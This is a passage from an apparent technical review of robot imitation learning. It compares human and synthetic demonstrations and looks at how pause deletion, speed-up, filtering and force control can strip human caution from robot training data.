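The distance between the two paths is the gap at the point on either path that lies farthest from the other path. A gap of less than one metre counted as a match. If the person steers 1.2 metres clear of a pedestrian and the planner passes at 0.3 metres, the paths can still match, even though most pedestrians would notice the difference.

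The measure also ignores time. If the operator stops for five seconds to let somebody cross and the planner drives the same line without stopping, the distance is zero. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, explains that most planners produce paths without precise timing. When Karnan compared speed and turning commands instead, the best planner's agreement with the human fell to about 60 per cent. The results jump at a difference of about 1.6, which Karnan links to the top speed of roughly 1.6 metres a second. That would fit a cluster of moments when either the person or the planner had stopped and the other was going at full speed.

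In about 5 per cent of cases, the planners' paths were more than three metres from the human's. Raj and colleagues inspected 50 of these cases and concluded that many required reasoning the planners lacked. In one example, a queue blocked the way, and the robot had to approach carefully and expect people to make room. In another, it had to let somebody pass before moving forward. Five per cent of an eight-hour day is 24 minutes, so a delivery robot would meet such situations regularly.

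The three planners designed to account for people matched the human paths less often than the plain one, at about 75 per cent for two and 60 per cent for the third. All four ran on default settings, which may not have suited a campus. The three may also have matched less often because they kept farther from people than the operators did, in which case the scripted behaviour was more cautious than the human behaviour.

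Human operators also drive differently from one another, so a policy has no single human standard to match. Karnan and colleagues trained a program to tell which of two operators was driving along the same road. From ten seconds of data, it was right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A policy trained on these recordings therefore learns some habits that are particular to one person.

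People seem to notice the difference between a planner and a policy learned from human driving. Fourteen participants met both in two simple encounters and rated how safe they felt at 4.71 out of 5 with the policy and 2.89 with the planner. Raj and colleagues later got mixed ratings with a wheeled robot. When a person approached head-on, the policy scored 3.63 and the planner 2.66, but at an intersection the policy scored 2.49 and the planner 3.98. These ratings measure comfort, which matters for robots in public places, but they don't count collisions or near misses.

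### Contact force

Force is the part of human care that teleoperation is least likely to capture. In Lin and colleagues' study, the trigger on the hand controller could only open or close the gripper, and the operator could not feel what it touched. A recording from this system shows when a person decided to grip, but contains no human judgment about how hard to grip.

Even where operators can set the gripper's opening, the force depends partly on the software. Many grippers try to reach a commanded opening and push harder the farther they are from it. The squeeze is then roughly

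F = k · e,

where e is how far inside the object's surface the commanded position lies, and k is the controller's gain. With k at 2 newtons per millimetre and e at 5 millimetres, the gripper squeezes with 10 newtons. Doubling the gain doubles the squeeze, though the operator's command has not changed. Guo and colleagues raised the gain on some grippers that could not keep up with faster motion. This solved their problem, but unless something limits the force, the same change can make a gripper squeeze harder than it did in the original demonstration.

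The Los Angeles Times points out that filming people with a phone strapped to their forehead doesn't capture force or grip.

An experiment could measure how much force feedback helps operators handle fragile objects. The same operators would handle eggs or thin plastic cups with the feedback on and off, while a sensor recorded the peak force. Balaji and colleagues found that operators did less damage when they could see it on screen, which suggests that force feedback would help. Without force feedback, a written force limit may protect a fragile object better than an operator's guess, which would favour scripted demonstrations.

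### Speeding up recordings

Developers often treat slow demonstrations as a defect. Guo and colleagues' method speeds them up while trying to protect the parts that need precision. It first trains a policy on the recordings at their original speed. For each moment, it draws many predicted actions from this policy and measures how widely they spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each action. If the predictions are nearly identical, the human operators probably all did the same thing, which suggests that the moment required precision. If the predictions vary, the operators probably had several acceptable choices. The method groups the moments into precise and casual stretches, speeds up the casual ones more, and trains a new policy on the result.

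In 11 simulated tasks, ACT, a commonly used type of policy, completed 77 per cent of runs when trained on recordings at their original speed. With DemoSpeedup, it completed 82 per cent and worked 2.1 times as fast. Much of the slowness in the recordings therefore did not help the robot finish its task. Simply playing the original policy's actions at double speed lowered success to 69 per cent.

But a movement can be dangerous without being precise. Suppose operators steer the arm past somebody's hand on the left, on the right or above it, each a third of the time. The entropy of their actions is log 3, or about 1.10. At the handle of a saucepan, they use one grasp 90 per cent of the time and two others 5 per cent each, which gives 0.39. The method would class the grasp as the precise part and speed up the movement past the hand. If operators slow down near the hand only some of the time,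 their actions vary even more, and the method would treat the movement as even less precise. Success rates would not reveal the loss of caution, although an arm moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy when it hits something.

Moon and colleagues instead take the pace from faster demonstrators. They trained a model to predict how fast a person would move along each part of a path, given the path's shape, wrist-camera images and the instruction. They then use the model to adjust the pace of teleoperated recordings to match that of handheld ones. This speeds up the recordings by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases and 1.28 elsewhere.

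The researchers used the fastest quarter of their handheld recordings to set the pace for the rest. A real robot running a policy trained on the adjusted recordings stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 seconds for a policy trained at the original pace. Each policy succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. The researchers did not test how the faster arm behaves around people, and they write that "real-world deployment near humans would require additional safety validation".

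The model accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in speed within a typical teleoperated recording. A reaction to a person outside the wrist camera's view would mostly fall in the other 6 per cent, along with the noise, so such reactions must be rare or small in this collection, which mostly records a robot handling objects. Retiming therefore probably removed little caution towards people here.

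The same technique could also add caution to synthetic data. A model trained on how fast people move when working beside a colleague could slow a planner's paths where those people slowed down, if its cameras could see the colleague.

### Deleting pauses

Developers have a good reason to delete pauses. Suppose an operator waits for three seconds in a recording with ten actions a second, and the camera image barely changes. A policy trained on this recording gets 30 examples of staying still and then one of moving, all with nearly the same image. If it always picks the most likely action, it will stop there and never start again. Policies that predict a longer sequence of actions at once are less likely to get stuck, because the sequence can include the end of the pause.

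Many pauses contain nothing worth keeping, such as those when participants were chatting over the laundry. But an operator who stops because a hand has moved into the path produces the same motionless frames, so a program that deletes all such frames also removes the record of that stop.

Some cleaning methods could do worse than that. In Moon and colleagues' method, pauses take up no time on the new clock, but the policy still trains on images from the original frames, each paired with the movements that come next on the new clock. If the operator stopped completely for three seconds because a hand was in the path, then at 15 frames a second about 45 images of the hand would be paired with continued movement. This would teach the robot to keep going where the operator had stopped.

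Before deleting a pause, a program can check whether anything else in the scene was moving. Operators can also press a button to mark a stop as deliberate. Neither step would catch every deliberate pause, but both would cost less than re-recording the demonstrations.

### Working conditions

The coffee-pouring operator interviewed by the Los Angeles Times repeats the task hundreds of times and says it can cause "some discomfort" and "becomes second nature after a while". *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes a 21-year-old engineering graduate who films herself doing chores such as folding towels. She makes about 90 four-minute videos a day, or six hours of footage.

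Repetition could make operators more careful or less. With practice, an operator may learn to leave a steady margin without thinking about it. But tired or bored operators may become less careful, and after the three-hundredth cup they have good reason to expect no surprises. A developer could check for either effect by comparing speed and clearance in the first and last hours of a shift.

Rules about which recordings count also shape how people move. The coffee operator deletes any attempt with a spill, which rewards careful pouring. *AI robots' 'physical' education* (Christopher, 2025) describes a towel folder in India who has to start again if a fold takes more than a minute, which rewards speed. Workers at the same firm told the Los Angeles Times that they sometimes have to delete 150 or 200 videos because of small errors in folding or placing. Most of these workers are engineers with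 little practice at folding towels, so their recordings may contain less of the skill developers want from human data.

Recording people at their real jobs avoids some of these problems. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers now wear cameras during their shifts. They know their work and face its real hazards, so their caution is more likely to be genuine than that of someone folding towels in a mock apartment. But many of them fear surveillance and losing their jobs, and people who think an employer is watching may work faster or follow the rules more closely than usual.

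## Recoveries and abandoned attempts missing from filtered data

The coffee-pouring operator deletes every attempt with a spill, and Peng and colleagues' program kept a run only if the robot completed the task and broke no rule. Both filters remove bad examples, but they also remove the caution that people show only after something has started to go wrong.

Suppose a glass starts to slip in 100 recordings. The operators put it down and stop in 40 of them. They carry on in the other 60, of which 45 succeed and 15 end in a spill. A filter that keeps only successes leaves 45 recordings, and in every one the operator carries on. A robot that copies them would always carry on, and with the operators' 75% success rate it would spill 25 glasses in 100, compared with the operators' 15.

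In general, the filtered data contains action a after observation o with frequency

P(a | o, success) = P(a | o) · P(success | o, a) / P(success | o).

If stopping means the task never gets finished, P(success | o, stop) is zero. Stopping then never appears in the filtered data, however often people did it and however much data the developer collects.

This filter can keep recoveries, because a run in which the operator regrips the glass and delivers it still counts as a success. Developers lose them when they also reject untidy runs. Demonstrations from a planner that never lets the glass slip contain no recoveries.

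| After the glass slips, the operator | Only tidy successes kept | All successes kept | All runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts it down, regrips it and delivers it | Missing | Present | Present |
| Asks a colleague for help, then delivers it | Missing | Present, but usually without the request | Present, but usually without the request |
| Puts it down and gives up | Missing | Missing | Present |

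### How small errors compound

Missing recoveries matter because a trained policy makes mistakes that its demonstrators did not. If a robot arm drifts a centimetre from the paths in the data, the camera image differs slightly from the training images, and the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse, which takes the arm further away. The policy has no example of how to get back because no demonstration starts from there.

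Suppose a policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the demonstrated states at each step. Over 500 steps, the chance that it leaves at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. If each step outside those states adds a one-point penalty, the average penalty per run is about 107 points if the policy never gets back, and at most 2.5 if it always gets back within five steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give general bounds for both situations. Let T be the number of steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the states the expert visits, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

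T²ε.

The square appears because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and each can spoil up to T later steps. Suppose instead that ε is the rate of disagreement in the states the learner itself visits. The bound is then

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With the figures above, the first bound is 250 points and the second, with u equal to 5, is 2.5.

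The second bound grows in proportion to T only if u stays small, which requires an expert who can quickly recover from the learner's mistakes. For example, an expert can steer a drifting arm back in a few steps. But when a mistake can't be undone, such as spilling hot coffee, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

One way to get recoveries into the data is to cause small errors on purpose. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) added noise to the demonstrator's commands, so the demonstrator had to keep correcting the robot. The policy learns the action the demonstrator intended in each state, so it copies the corrections but not the noise.

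The noise should resemble the errors the trained robot will make. The researchers therefore trained a first policy on 10 undisturbed demonstrations, measured how its actions differed from the demonstrator's, and shaped the noise to match. Four people then gave 30 more demonstrations with each method, teaching a robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. The robot succeeded in 79 per cent of trials with noisy demonstrations and 49 per cent with ordinary ones. Doubling the noise gave 72 per cent, perhaps because it was too much for the demonstrators. A trial counted as a success if the robot found the bottle and cleared a path to it, so the figures don't show whether it knocked anything over.

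DART also worked in simulation with a trained policy as the demonstrator, so a program can supply this kind of recovery too. But a robot trained with small disturbances learns to correct small deviations, not what to do once the glass is rolling across the table.

### Labelling the learner's own states

In DAgger, the expert labels the states the learner reaches, so the examples start from the learner's actual mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested it on two video games, using a human expert for one and a planner for the other.

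In the racing game, a person showed the program how to steer. When trained only on the person's laps, the program did not improve with more of them, because most were alike and contained few recoveries. Extra safe demonstrations likewise helped little in Peng and colleagues' Cabinet tasks. With DAgger, the racing program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, each adding about one lap of data.

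The other game was Super Mario Bros., where the planner had complete information and always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because no demonstration began with the player pressed against one. Once the planner had labelled such positions, the player learned to get free.

The human laps and the planner's runs both lacked examples of recovery, and the same method supplied them. In these games, the examples were missing because the expert rarely got into trouble, and it made little difference whether the expert was a person.

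DAgger is harder to use on a real robot because a half-trained policy may be in control while the expert supplies the labels. People also rely on feeling the effect of their own actions, so their labels can get worse when the robot doesn't carry those actions out.

### Letting a person take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets a person decide who is in control. The person watches the robot, takes over when it seems to be entering an unsafe state, steers it back to safety and then returns control. Only the stretches under the person's control go into the dataset.

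The researchers tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the car learned to avoid collisions and stay on the road faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain behavioral cloning. The method depends on a person who can spot danger and react in time, and the researchers advise against using it where people can't do this.

An operator who takes over from a robot does not always perform a recovery. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a recovery, which returns the robot to a familiar earlier position, from a correction, which moves the task forward from wherever the robot is. In a simulated assembly task, ordinary takeover data contained three to ten times as much correction as recovery. The researchers therefore told operators to recover first, then correct, and then end the run.

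With five hours of data, including recoveries and corrections, their robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3 per cent of trials. An earlier system reached 75 per cent with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The comparison is loose because the robots and models differed, but on the group's own robot the new method was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting full demonstrations.

One run in the simulated task shows why backing off matters for safety. A policy trained only on full demonstrations kept pushing with excessive force until the part went in, and the run counted as a success.

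Retrying has its own risks. If a robot succeeds on 60 per cent of attempts, allowing it up to three raises its success rate to about 94 per cent, but also raises the average number of attempts from 1 to 1.56. If every attempt is equally likely to break something, the robot will break things about 56 per cent more often, so it also needs to learn when to give up.

Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, argue that most remedies for compounding error need an expert on call or repeated practice in a simulator, which may be too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems. Their method trains the policy to avoid the errors that would grow fastest and adds a controller that compensates for disturbances. It needs a mathematical model of how the system moves, which is easier to obtain for an aircraft than for kitchen tasks.

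### Learning from failures in deployment

Takeover methods usually throw away what the robot did before the person stepped in. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, kept it. Their method, RECAP, has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator correcting it, and people label each run as a success or a failure.
2. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed runs get a very low value.
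3. The value function is used to label each action "positive" or "negative", depending on how the outcome compares with what it predicted.
4. The policy trains on all the data with these labels as part of its input. In use, developers set the label to "positive".

The policy can therefore learn from a failed run without copying it. Adding data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled how many tasks it completed per hour in espresso making and mixed laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate on them.

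In a test where the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97 per cent without any human corrections or new demonstrations. People still decided what counted as a failure. Amin and colleagues say that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over from the robot is disruptive and even experts do it inconsistently.

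RECAP rewards speed, however, which could penalize caution. Every step before success subtracts one point, and the robot takes 50 steps a second, so it loses 50 points if it waits one second for somebody's hand to move. The method may label the wait "negative" unless the value function has learned to expect a delay when a hand is in the way. A failure label for hitting the hand would help only if the training data included such accidents.

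Human corrections are exempt because RECAP always labels them "positive". *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method for a humanoid shop robot, does the same. If an operator takes over to wait, the wait stays in the data as a good example. A careless correction also stays, because the rule assumes that operators always correct the robot well.

### Which recoveries need a person

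Ordinary human datasets seldom show people recovering from slips. Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68 per cent of episodes, and a correction in 16.58 per cent, in a 1 per cent sample of DROID, a widely used collection of teleoperated robot demonstrations. Ye and colleagues list failure and recovery data among the main things robot datasets still lack.

Filtering can remove some of the few recoveries that exist. *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes several programs that clean up demonstrations. One uses a learned measure of progress to decide which steps to remove. Putting a slipping glass back on the table undoes progress, so a program like this could delete the most careful part of the recording, just as deleting pauses can remove a deliberate stop. Another favours demonstrations that improve the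 trained policy's results, so it might keep a useful recovery.

The same paper shows that software can be designed to generate recoveries. Its method, PGDG, starts from one human demonstration, adapts it to new object positions, varies the robot's movements and runs the results in simulation. It keeps successful runs, favouring those that strayed moderately far from the demonstration, and removes near-duplicates. It then computes better actions for the riskiest moments.

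In simulated trials of a task in which two arms flip a cardboard box, a policy trained on PGDG's data succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for a policy whose training data had only been adapted to new positions. On the real robot, the success rates were 82 and 35 per cent. A program can therefore produce many of the recoveries that clean demonstrations lack, at least when it can check whether the task has succeeded. But PGDG also discards every run that fails, so its data contains no abandoned attempts.

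The judgment that something is going wrong is harder to generate. The drivers in Kelly and colleagues' study had no written definition of an unsafe state. They took over when a situation looked dangerous to them, and the recording shows when they did, even if they could not have explained why.

### Stopping and asking for help

None of these methods trains a policy on examples where stopping or asking for help is labelled as the correct decision. Kim and colleagues' safe failures come close, but they did not train a robot on them. The other substitute is a log of when people took over.

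Kelly and colleagues used such a log to estimate when a policy should no longer be trusted. They trained several copies of the policy and used disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. They recorded the uncertainty each time the driver took over and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. To check the threshold, they started the trained policy in states on either side of it and compared the rates of collisions and road departures. They concluded that the threshold was meaningful, but left it to future work to have the car hand over control above it. Drivers need time to notice danger, so a threshold based on their takeovers may trigger slightly late.

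*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot ask for help when copies of its policy disagree too much or the estimated risk of not finishing is too high. The user chooses how often the robot may ask. If the user chooses 1 per cent, the program sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of the states the robot has already visited exceed it. The thresholds therefore depend on how much time the supervisor has rather than how much danger is acceptable.

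The method seems to improve the timing of requests. In a study with 10 users, each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80 per cent better than with the next best method and interrupted the users less, so asking more often can't explain the improvement. But the robot estimates only the risk of not finishing its task. A robot that is about to brush somebody's hand on the way to a successful delivery could have a very low risk score and never ask for help. Gao and colleagues warn that reducing human interventions may save money but can undermine safety if the robot needed the help.

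To find out whether a policy stops at the right time, a researcher has to count both missed stops and needless ones. Suppose a person's hand moves into the robot's path in 20 of 1,000 runs. One policy stops in 18 of those 20 runs and in 30 of the other 980. A second policy also stops in 18 of the 20, but in 490 of the other 980. The two would score the same on a test that includes only the dangerous runs, although the second stops needlessly in half of the safe ones and its owner would probably turn the stopping feature off. The researcher should also record how far the hand was from the arm when the robot stopped, since a robot can stop in a dangerous run but too late.

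Some of Cui and colleagues' robots halted needlessly, while Boyalakuntla and colleagues' robot never learned to stop when it had lost track of the scene. Developers could start collecting better examples by counting a justified stop as a success and having the operator record the reason. They can't just keep every unfinished run, because operators also give up when they are tired or the controller is awkward, and a robot that copied those runs would learn to stop when nothing was wrong.

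## Robots trained on human data compared with robots trained on synthetic data

Several research groups have trained the same kind of robot policy on human and on synthetic demonstrations and compared the results. In the more recent comparisons, policies trained on synthetic data usually completed their tasks at least as often as those trained on human data. But the researchers measured task success rather than safety, and many of them changed other things besides the source of the data, so their results are only indirect evidence about missing precautions.

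### Demonstrations by trained agents

In early comparisons, the synthetic demonstrator was often an agent that had learned the task by trial and error in simulation. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to find which versions of an imitation method work best. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are "not a good proxy for human data", because the settings that worked best with artificial demonstrations often did not work best with human ones.

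Despite the half-million agents, this conclusion has limited support because only two of the ten datasets came from people. In one, a person used a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door, and in the other, to hammer in a nail. Each dataset had 11 demonstrations. The human demonstrations were also harder to copy for reasons unrelated to skill or caution. The person could stop when the task seemed finished, while the trained agent always had to continue for 200 steps. The researchers also suspect that some of the hammering demonstrations had failed, and they say that two tasks are too few for general conclusions.

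The method was adversarial imitation, which differs from behaviour cloning. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator, and the policy earns a reward for raising D. With synthetic demonstrations, the best reward was ln D − ln(1 − D). With human ones, it was −ln(1 − D). If the discriminator is perfect, the first reward makes the policy minimise

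D_KL(π‖E) = Σₓ π(x) ln(π(x) / E(x)),

where π(x) and E(x) are how often the policy and the demonstrator do x. This measure barely penalises omissions. Suppose a demonstrator spends 2 per cent of the time waiting for somebody's hand to move. A policy that never waits, but otherwise behaves identically, gets a penalty of ln(1 / 0.98), or about 0.02. A policy that does anything the demonstrator never did gets an infinite one. The second reward minimises a symmetric measure, which gives omissions and additions the same weight. Orsini and colleagues did not study precautions, but their result suggests that a developer who tunes a method on synthetic data could end up with a version that tolerates missing ones.

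*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared three sources of training data in a benchmark called robomimic. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, and six operators of varying skill together recorded 300. The machine-generated data came from an agent that learned by trial and error, with 300 runs from each of several stages of its training. The table shows success rates in simulation for a policy that receives only the current observation and for one with a memory.

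| Task and policy | Trained agent's data | One experienced operator | Six operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, no memory | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, memory | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can, no memory | 65% | 95% | 86% |
| Move a can, memory | 69% | 100% | 100% |

Robots trained on human data performed much better, but the comparison was not designed to be a fair test of machine data. The machine data deliberately included runs from early in training, when the agent was still bad at the task. It also covered only these two tasks, because the agent could not learn the others. On the harder tasks, human demonstrations were therefore useful because they were the only data available.

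Which person gave the demonstrations mattered about as much as whether a person or a machine gave them. On a task of fitting a nut onto a rod, policies with a memory succeeded 66 per cent of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, and 39 per cent when trained on 100 from the two least experienced. The less skilled operators also took longer, which is another reason not to treat slow human recordings as careful ones.

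### Scripts compared with people

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, which introduced ACT, the type of policy that Guo and colleagues later trained on sped-up recordings. For two simulated tasks, they collected 50 successful demonstrations from a script and 50 from a person, and trained the same learner on each set. The script-trained policy passed a cube from one arm to the other in 86 per cent of trials, and the human-trained one in 50 per cent. For inserting a peg into a socket, the figures were 32 and 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to variety in the human motions. For example, a person hands over an object in a slightly different place in mid-air each time.

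During training, ACT uses an encoder that compresses each demonstrated sequence of actions into a short code meant to capture the demonstrator's style. The same paper reported that without the encoder, average success on human data fell from 35.3 to 2 per cent, while success on scripted data hardly changed. This suggested that human demonstrations contain something scripted ones lack, and that a policy cannot learn from them without the right component.

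Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the test in September 2026 with the original code and did not reproduce that drop. In the first re-run, policies trained with the encoder succeeded 26.0 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for those trained without it. Video compression had slightly altered the training images, so Kang repeated the comparison with the original images and ten pairs of training runs. This time the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6 points. The encoder may help or hurt a little, but Kang found no sign of a 33-point effect. The cause of the original result is still unknown, partly because the 2023 paper does not state how long the researchers trained the policies in that test.

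Kang also found that, with ACT's usual settings, the code carried almost no useful information on these tasks. When Kang changed the settings, the code helped to reconstruct the actions but still did not reliably predict the speed or timing of a whole demonstration. ACT also sets the code to zero when the robot is working. The encoder is therefore unlikely to pass an operator's careful style on to the robot.

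The advantage of scripted data survived the re-run. These are success rates after 100,000 training steps, with the encoder:

| Task and code | Human data | Scripted data |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a cube, original code | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| Pass a cube, Kang's code | 74.4% | 97.4% |
| Insert a peg, original code | 17.1% | 50.4% |
| Insert a peg, Kang's code | 15.5% | 49.6% |

The human-trained policies had 500 steps to insert the peg and the script-trained ones had 400, so lack of time does not explain the gap on that task. A time limit can still distort this kind of test. The cube-passing task has a limit of 400 steps, or eight seconds at ACT's usual 50 steps a second. A policy that paused for several seconds to let somebody move could run out of time and score the same as one that dropped the cube.

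Kang points out that ACT's training could also erase human caution. ACT minimises the absolute error of its predictions, which makes it predict the median of the demonstrated actions. Suppose an operator slows to 10 centimetres a second near somebody's hand in 20 of 50 recordings, and passes at 30 centimetres a second in the rest. The average speed is 22, but the median is 30, so the robot would not slow down. Such a policy drops any precaution that appears in fewer than half the recordings of a situation. A script with a speed limit would slow down in all 50 recordings, and the policy would learn to do the same.

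### Planners that wander

Some synthetic demonstrations are less consistent than a script's. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied demonstrations from a popular planning method, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), in *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* An RRT planner builds a branching map of the positions it can reach. It picks a position at random, finds the nearest point already on the map, and extends a branch from there towards the new position. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal. The method is good at finding a path, but the path depends on which positions were picked, so two runs from the same start can differ quite a lot.

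Two robot arms had to turn a cylinder, 60 centimetres across, through 180 degrees. The researchers compared the RRT planner with a greedy planner that always turned the cylinder towards the goal and changed grip only when an arm could bend no further.

Like Guo and colleagues, they measured inconsistency with entropy, here scaled so that the maximum is 1. With 16 possible directions of movement, for instance, an even split between two of them scores log₁₆ 2, or 0.25. The RRT planner scored higher than the greedy one at most positions of the cylinder. In most stages of the task, it was close to a coin toss whether the RRT planner would change its grip, and it sometimes moved the cylinder away from the goal. Policies trained on the two sets of demonstrations had these success rates:

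| Number of demonstrations | RRT planner | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

The task, learner and number of demonstrations were the same, so the planner must account for most of the difference. At 100 demonstrations the gap was 55 points, wider than the 36 points between scripted and human demonstrations in Zhao and colleagues' cube task. Knowing that data is synthetic is therefore not enough to predict how well a policy will learn from it. The finding also weakens the idea that human data is hard to imitate because it is human. A learner that has seen few examples struggles with any demonstrator, human or not, that does different things in the same situation.

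CuRobo, the planner used for both of the safety datasets described earlier, looks for smooth paths and is probably one of the more consistent planners. But a planner can be consistent without being cautious. The greedy planner was easy to copy because it always headed for the goal, and one that always passed a person's hand at full speed would be just as easy to copy.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a robot hand to turn a cube, using a third planner that worked from a fixed set of grips and movements. On the real hand, the policy succeeded in 15 of 24 trials. It most often failed when the cube landed in a position missing from the training data, because it had no example of how to recover. The planner could not generate such an example because it could not find a solution from an arbitrary position.

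### Data grown from human recordings

MimicGen generates robot demonstrations by shifting segments of a few human recordings to fit new object positions. In *MimicGen*, Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) trained some policies on 200 demonstrations that the program had generated from 10 human ones, and others on 200 demonstrations that people had recorded in full. The two kinds of policy succeeded about equally often on most of the tasks they compared.

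The program can also generate many more demonstrations than it started with. Training on 1,000 generated demonstrations instead of the 10 originals raised success at threading a needle through a hole from 19 to 98 per cent, and success at a three-piece assembly from 1 to 82 per cent. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 5,000 brought little further improvement.

This is good evidence that developers can replace most human recordings of a task without losing task success, but weaker evidence that they can do without people, because every generated demonstration replays a person's movements. MimicGen keeps the gripper's path relative to the object at every step, so if the operator slowed down before a grasp, the copy does too. A detour around a bystander's hand would transfer less well because, as with Cui and colleagues' key poses, it would move with the object and not with the hand.

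Most of the generated demonstrations can also come from only a few recordings. In one gear-assembly task, three of the ten original recordings produced more than 850 of the 1,000 generated demonstrations, because attempts based on the others failed more often and the filter removed failures. If the operator checked the workspace in only one original recording, that check could appear in many of the generated demonstrations or in none, depending on how often attempts based on that recording succeeded.

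MimicGen joins its segments with straight-line movements, which can pass through obstacles. On a real arm, the researchers used ten times as many steps for these joins to protect the hardware. The resulting policies stacked blocks in 36 per cent of trials and loaded a coffee machine in 14 per cent, well below the rates in simulation. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that the longer joins may be one reason, since the policy can get little information from the camera image about what to do during them. If so, a precaution in the data made the task harder to learn, and a developer who looked only at success rates would be tempted to remove it.

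*SkillMimicGen* (Garrett, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024), a successor to MimicGen, keeps human motion only where the gripper handles an object and plans the travel in between, as DemoGen does. In most of the experiments, the operator never demonstrated the travel, because a planner moved the arm between grasps during recording. The system generated more than 24,000 demonstrations from 60 human ones, and its policies were on average 24 per cent more successful than MimicGen's.

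The finished robot also uses a planner to travel, so better data is only one possible reason for the improvement. Still, replacing the human part of the travel seems to have helped, and paths from a planner that checks for obstacles are likely to cause fewer collisions than MimicGen's straight lines. But the replacement also removes any human habit of keeping well away from people on the way.

### Wholly synthetic data at large scale

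The strongest evidence for synthetic data comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which a policy learns general skills before developers adapt it to a task. For *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 630,000 demonstrations, or 7,433 hours, without human operators. Scripts set the key positions for each skill, cuRobo planned the motion between them, and the program kept only successful runs. Each demonstration cost less than a third of a cent.

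The group used this data to pretrain a policy with the same design as Physical Intelligence's π0, and compared it with the official π0, which was trained on about 10,000 hours of real-robot data. Both then received the same further training. On 49 simulated tasks, the synthetic version succeeded in 60.0 per cent of trials in tidy scenes and the official one in 55.0 per cent. In cluttered scenes, the rates were 26.5 and 20.0 per cent. A policy with no robot pretraining succeeded in 23.5 per cent of trials in tidy scenes and 2.5 per cent in cluttered ones.

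These tests took place in simulation, which could favour a model pretrained there. But the synthetic version also did well on real robots, where it was 6.2 points ahead on average across five everyday tasks, such as heating a sandwich and sweeping up rubbish. On four tasks that needed more dexterity, such as folding clothes and unscrewing bottle caps, the two versions were roughly level.

The training data for the official π0 is private, so nobody outside the company can match its tasks, robots or scenes. Tian and colleagues made a more open comparison by pretraining the same design on each of four public datasets. The last two columns show success on real robots.

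| Pretraining data | Source | Simulation, tidy | Simulation, cluttered | Sorting rubbish | Passing a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Real robots | 32.5% | 11.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| AgiBot World | Real robots | 52.5% | 12.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| RoboCasa | Simulation, grown from human recordings | 50.0% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| InternData-A1 | Simulation, scripts and a planner | 60.0% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

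Simulated data produced both the best and the worst results on real robots, and the worst came from the dataset that had started with human recordings. Tian and colleagues credit their result to more realistic images and more data. The 90 per cent result for sorting rubbish is flattering, because the synthetic dataset includes more than 13,000 demonstrations of that task. In passing a bottle, its lead over AgiBot World was one run in 30.

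The group also compared simulated and real demonstrations of single tasks, starting from the same pretrained policy each time. For sorting rubbish and wiping a stain, 200 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 200 real ones. For flipping a package and picking up an object named in an instruction, matching 200 real demonstrations took about 1,600 simulated ones. This comparison kept the policy and task the same, although the policy had already been trained extensively in simulation. With 30 trials per policy, a success rate of 50 per cent is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so policies with similar results could still differ considerably in their true success rates.

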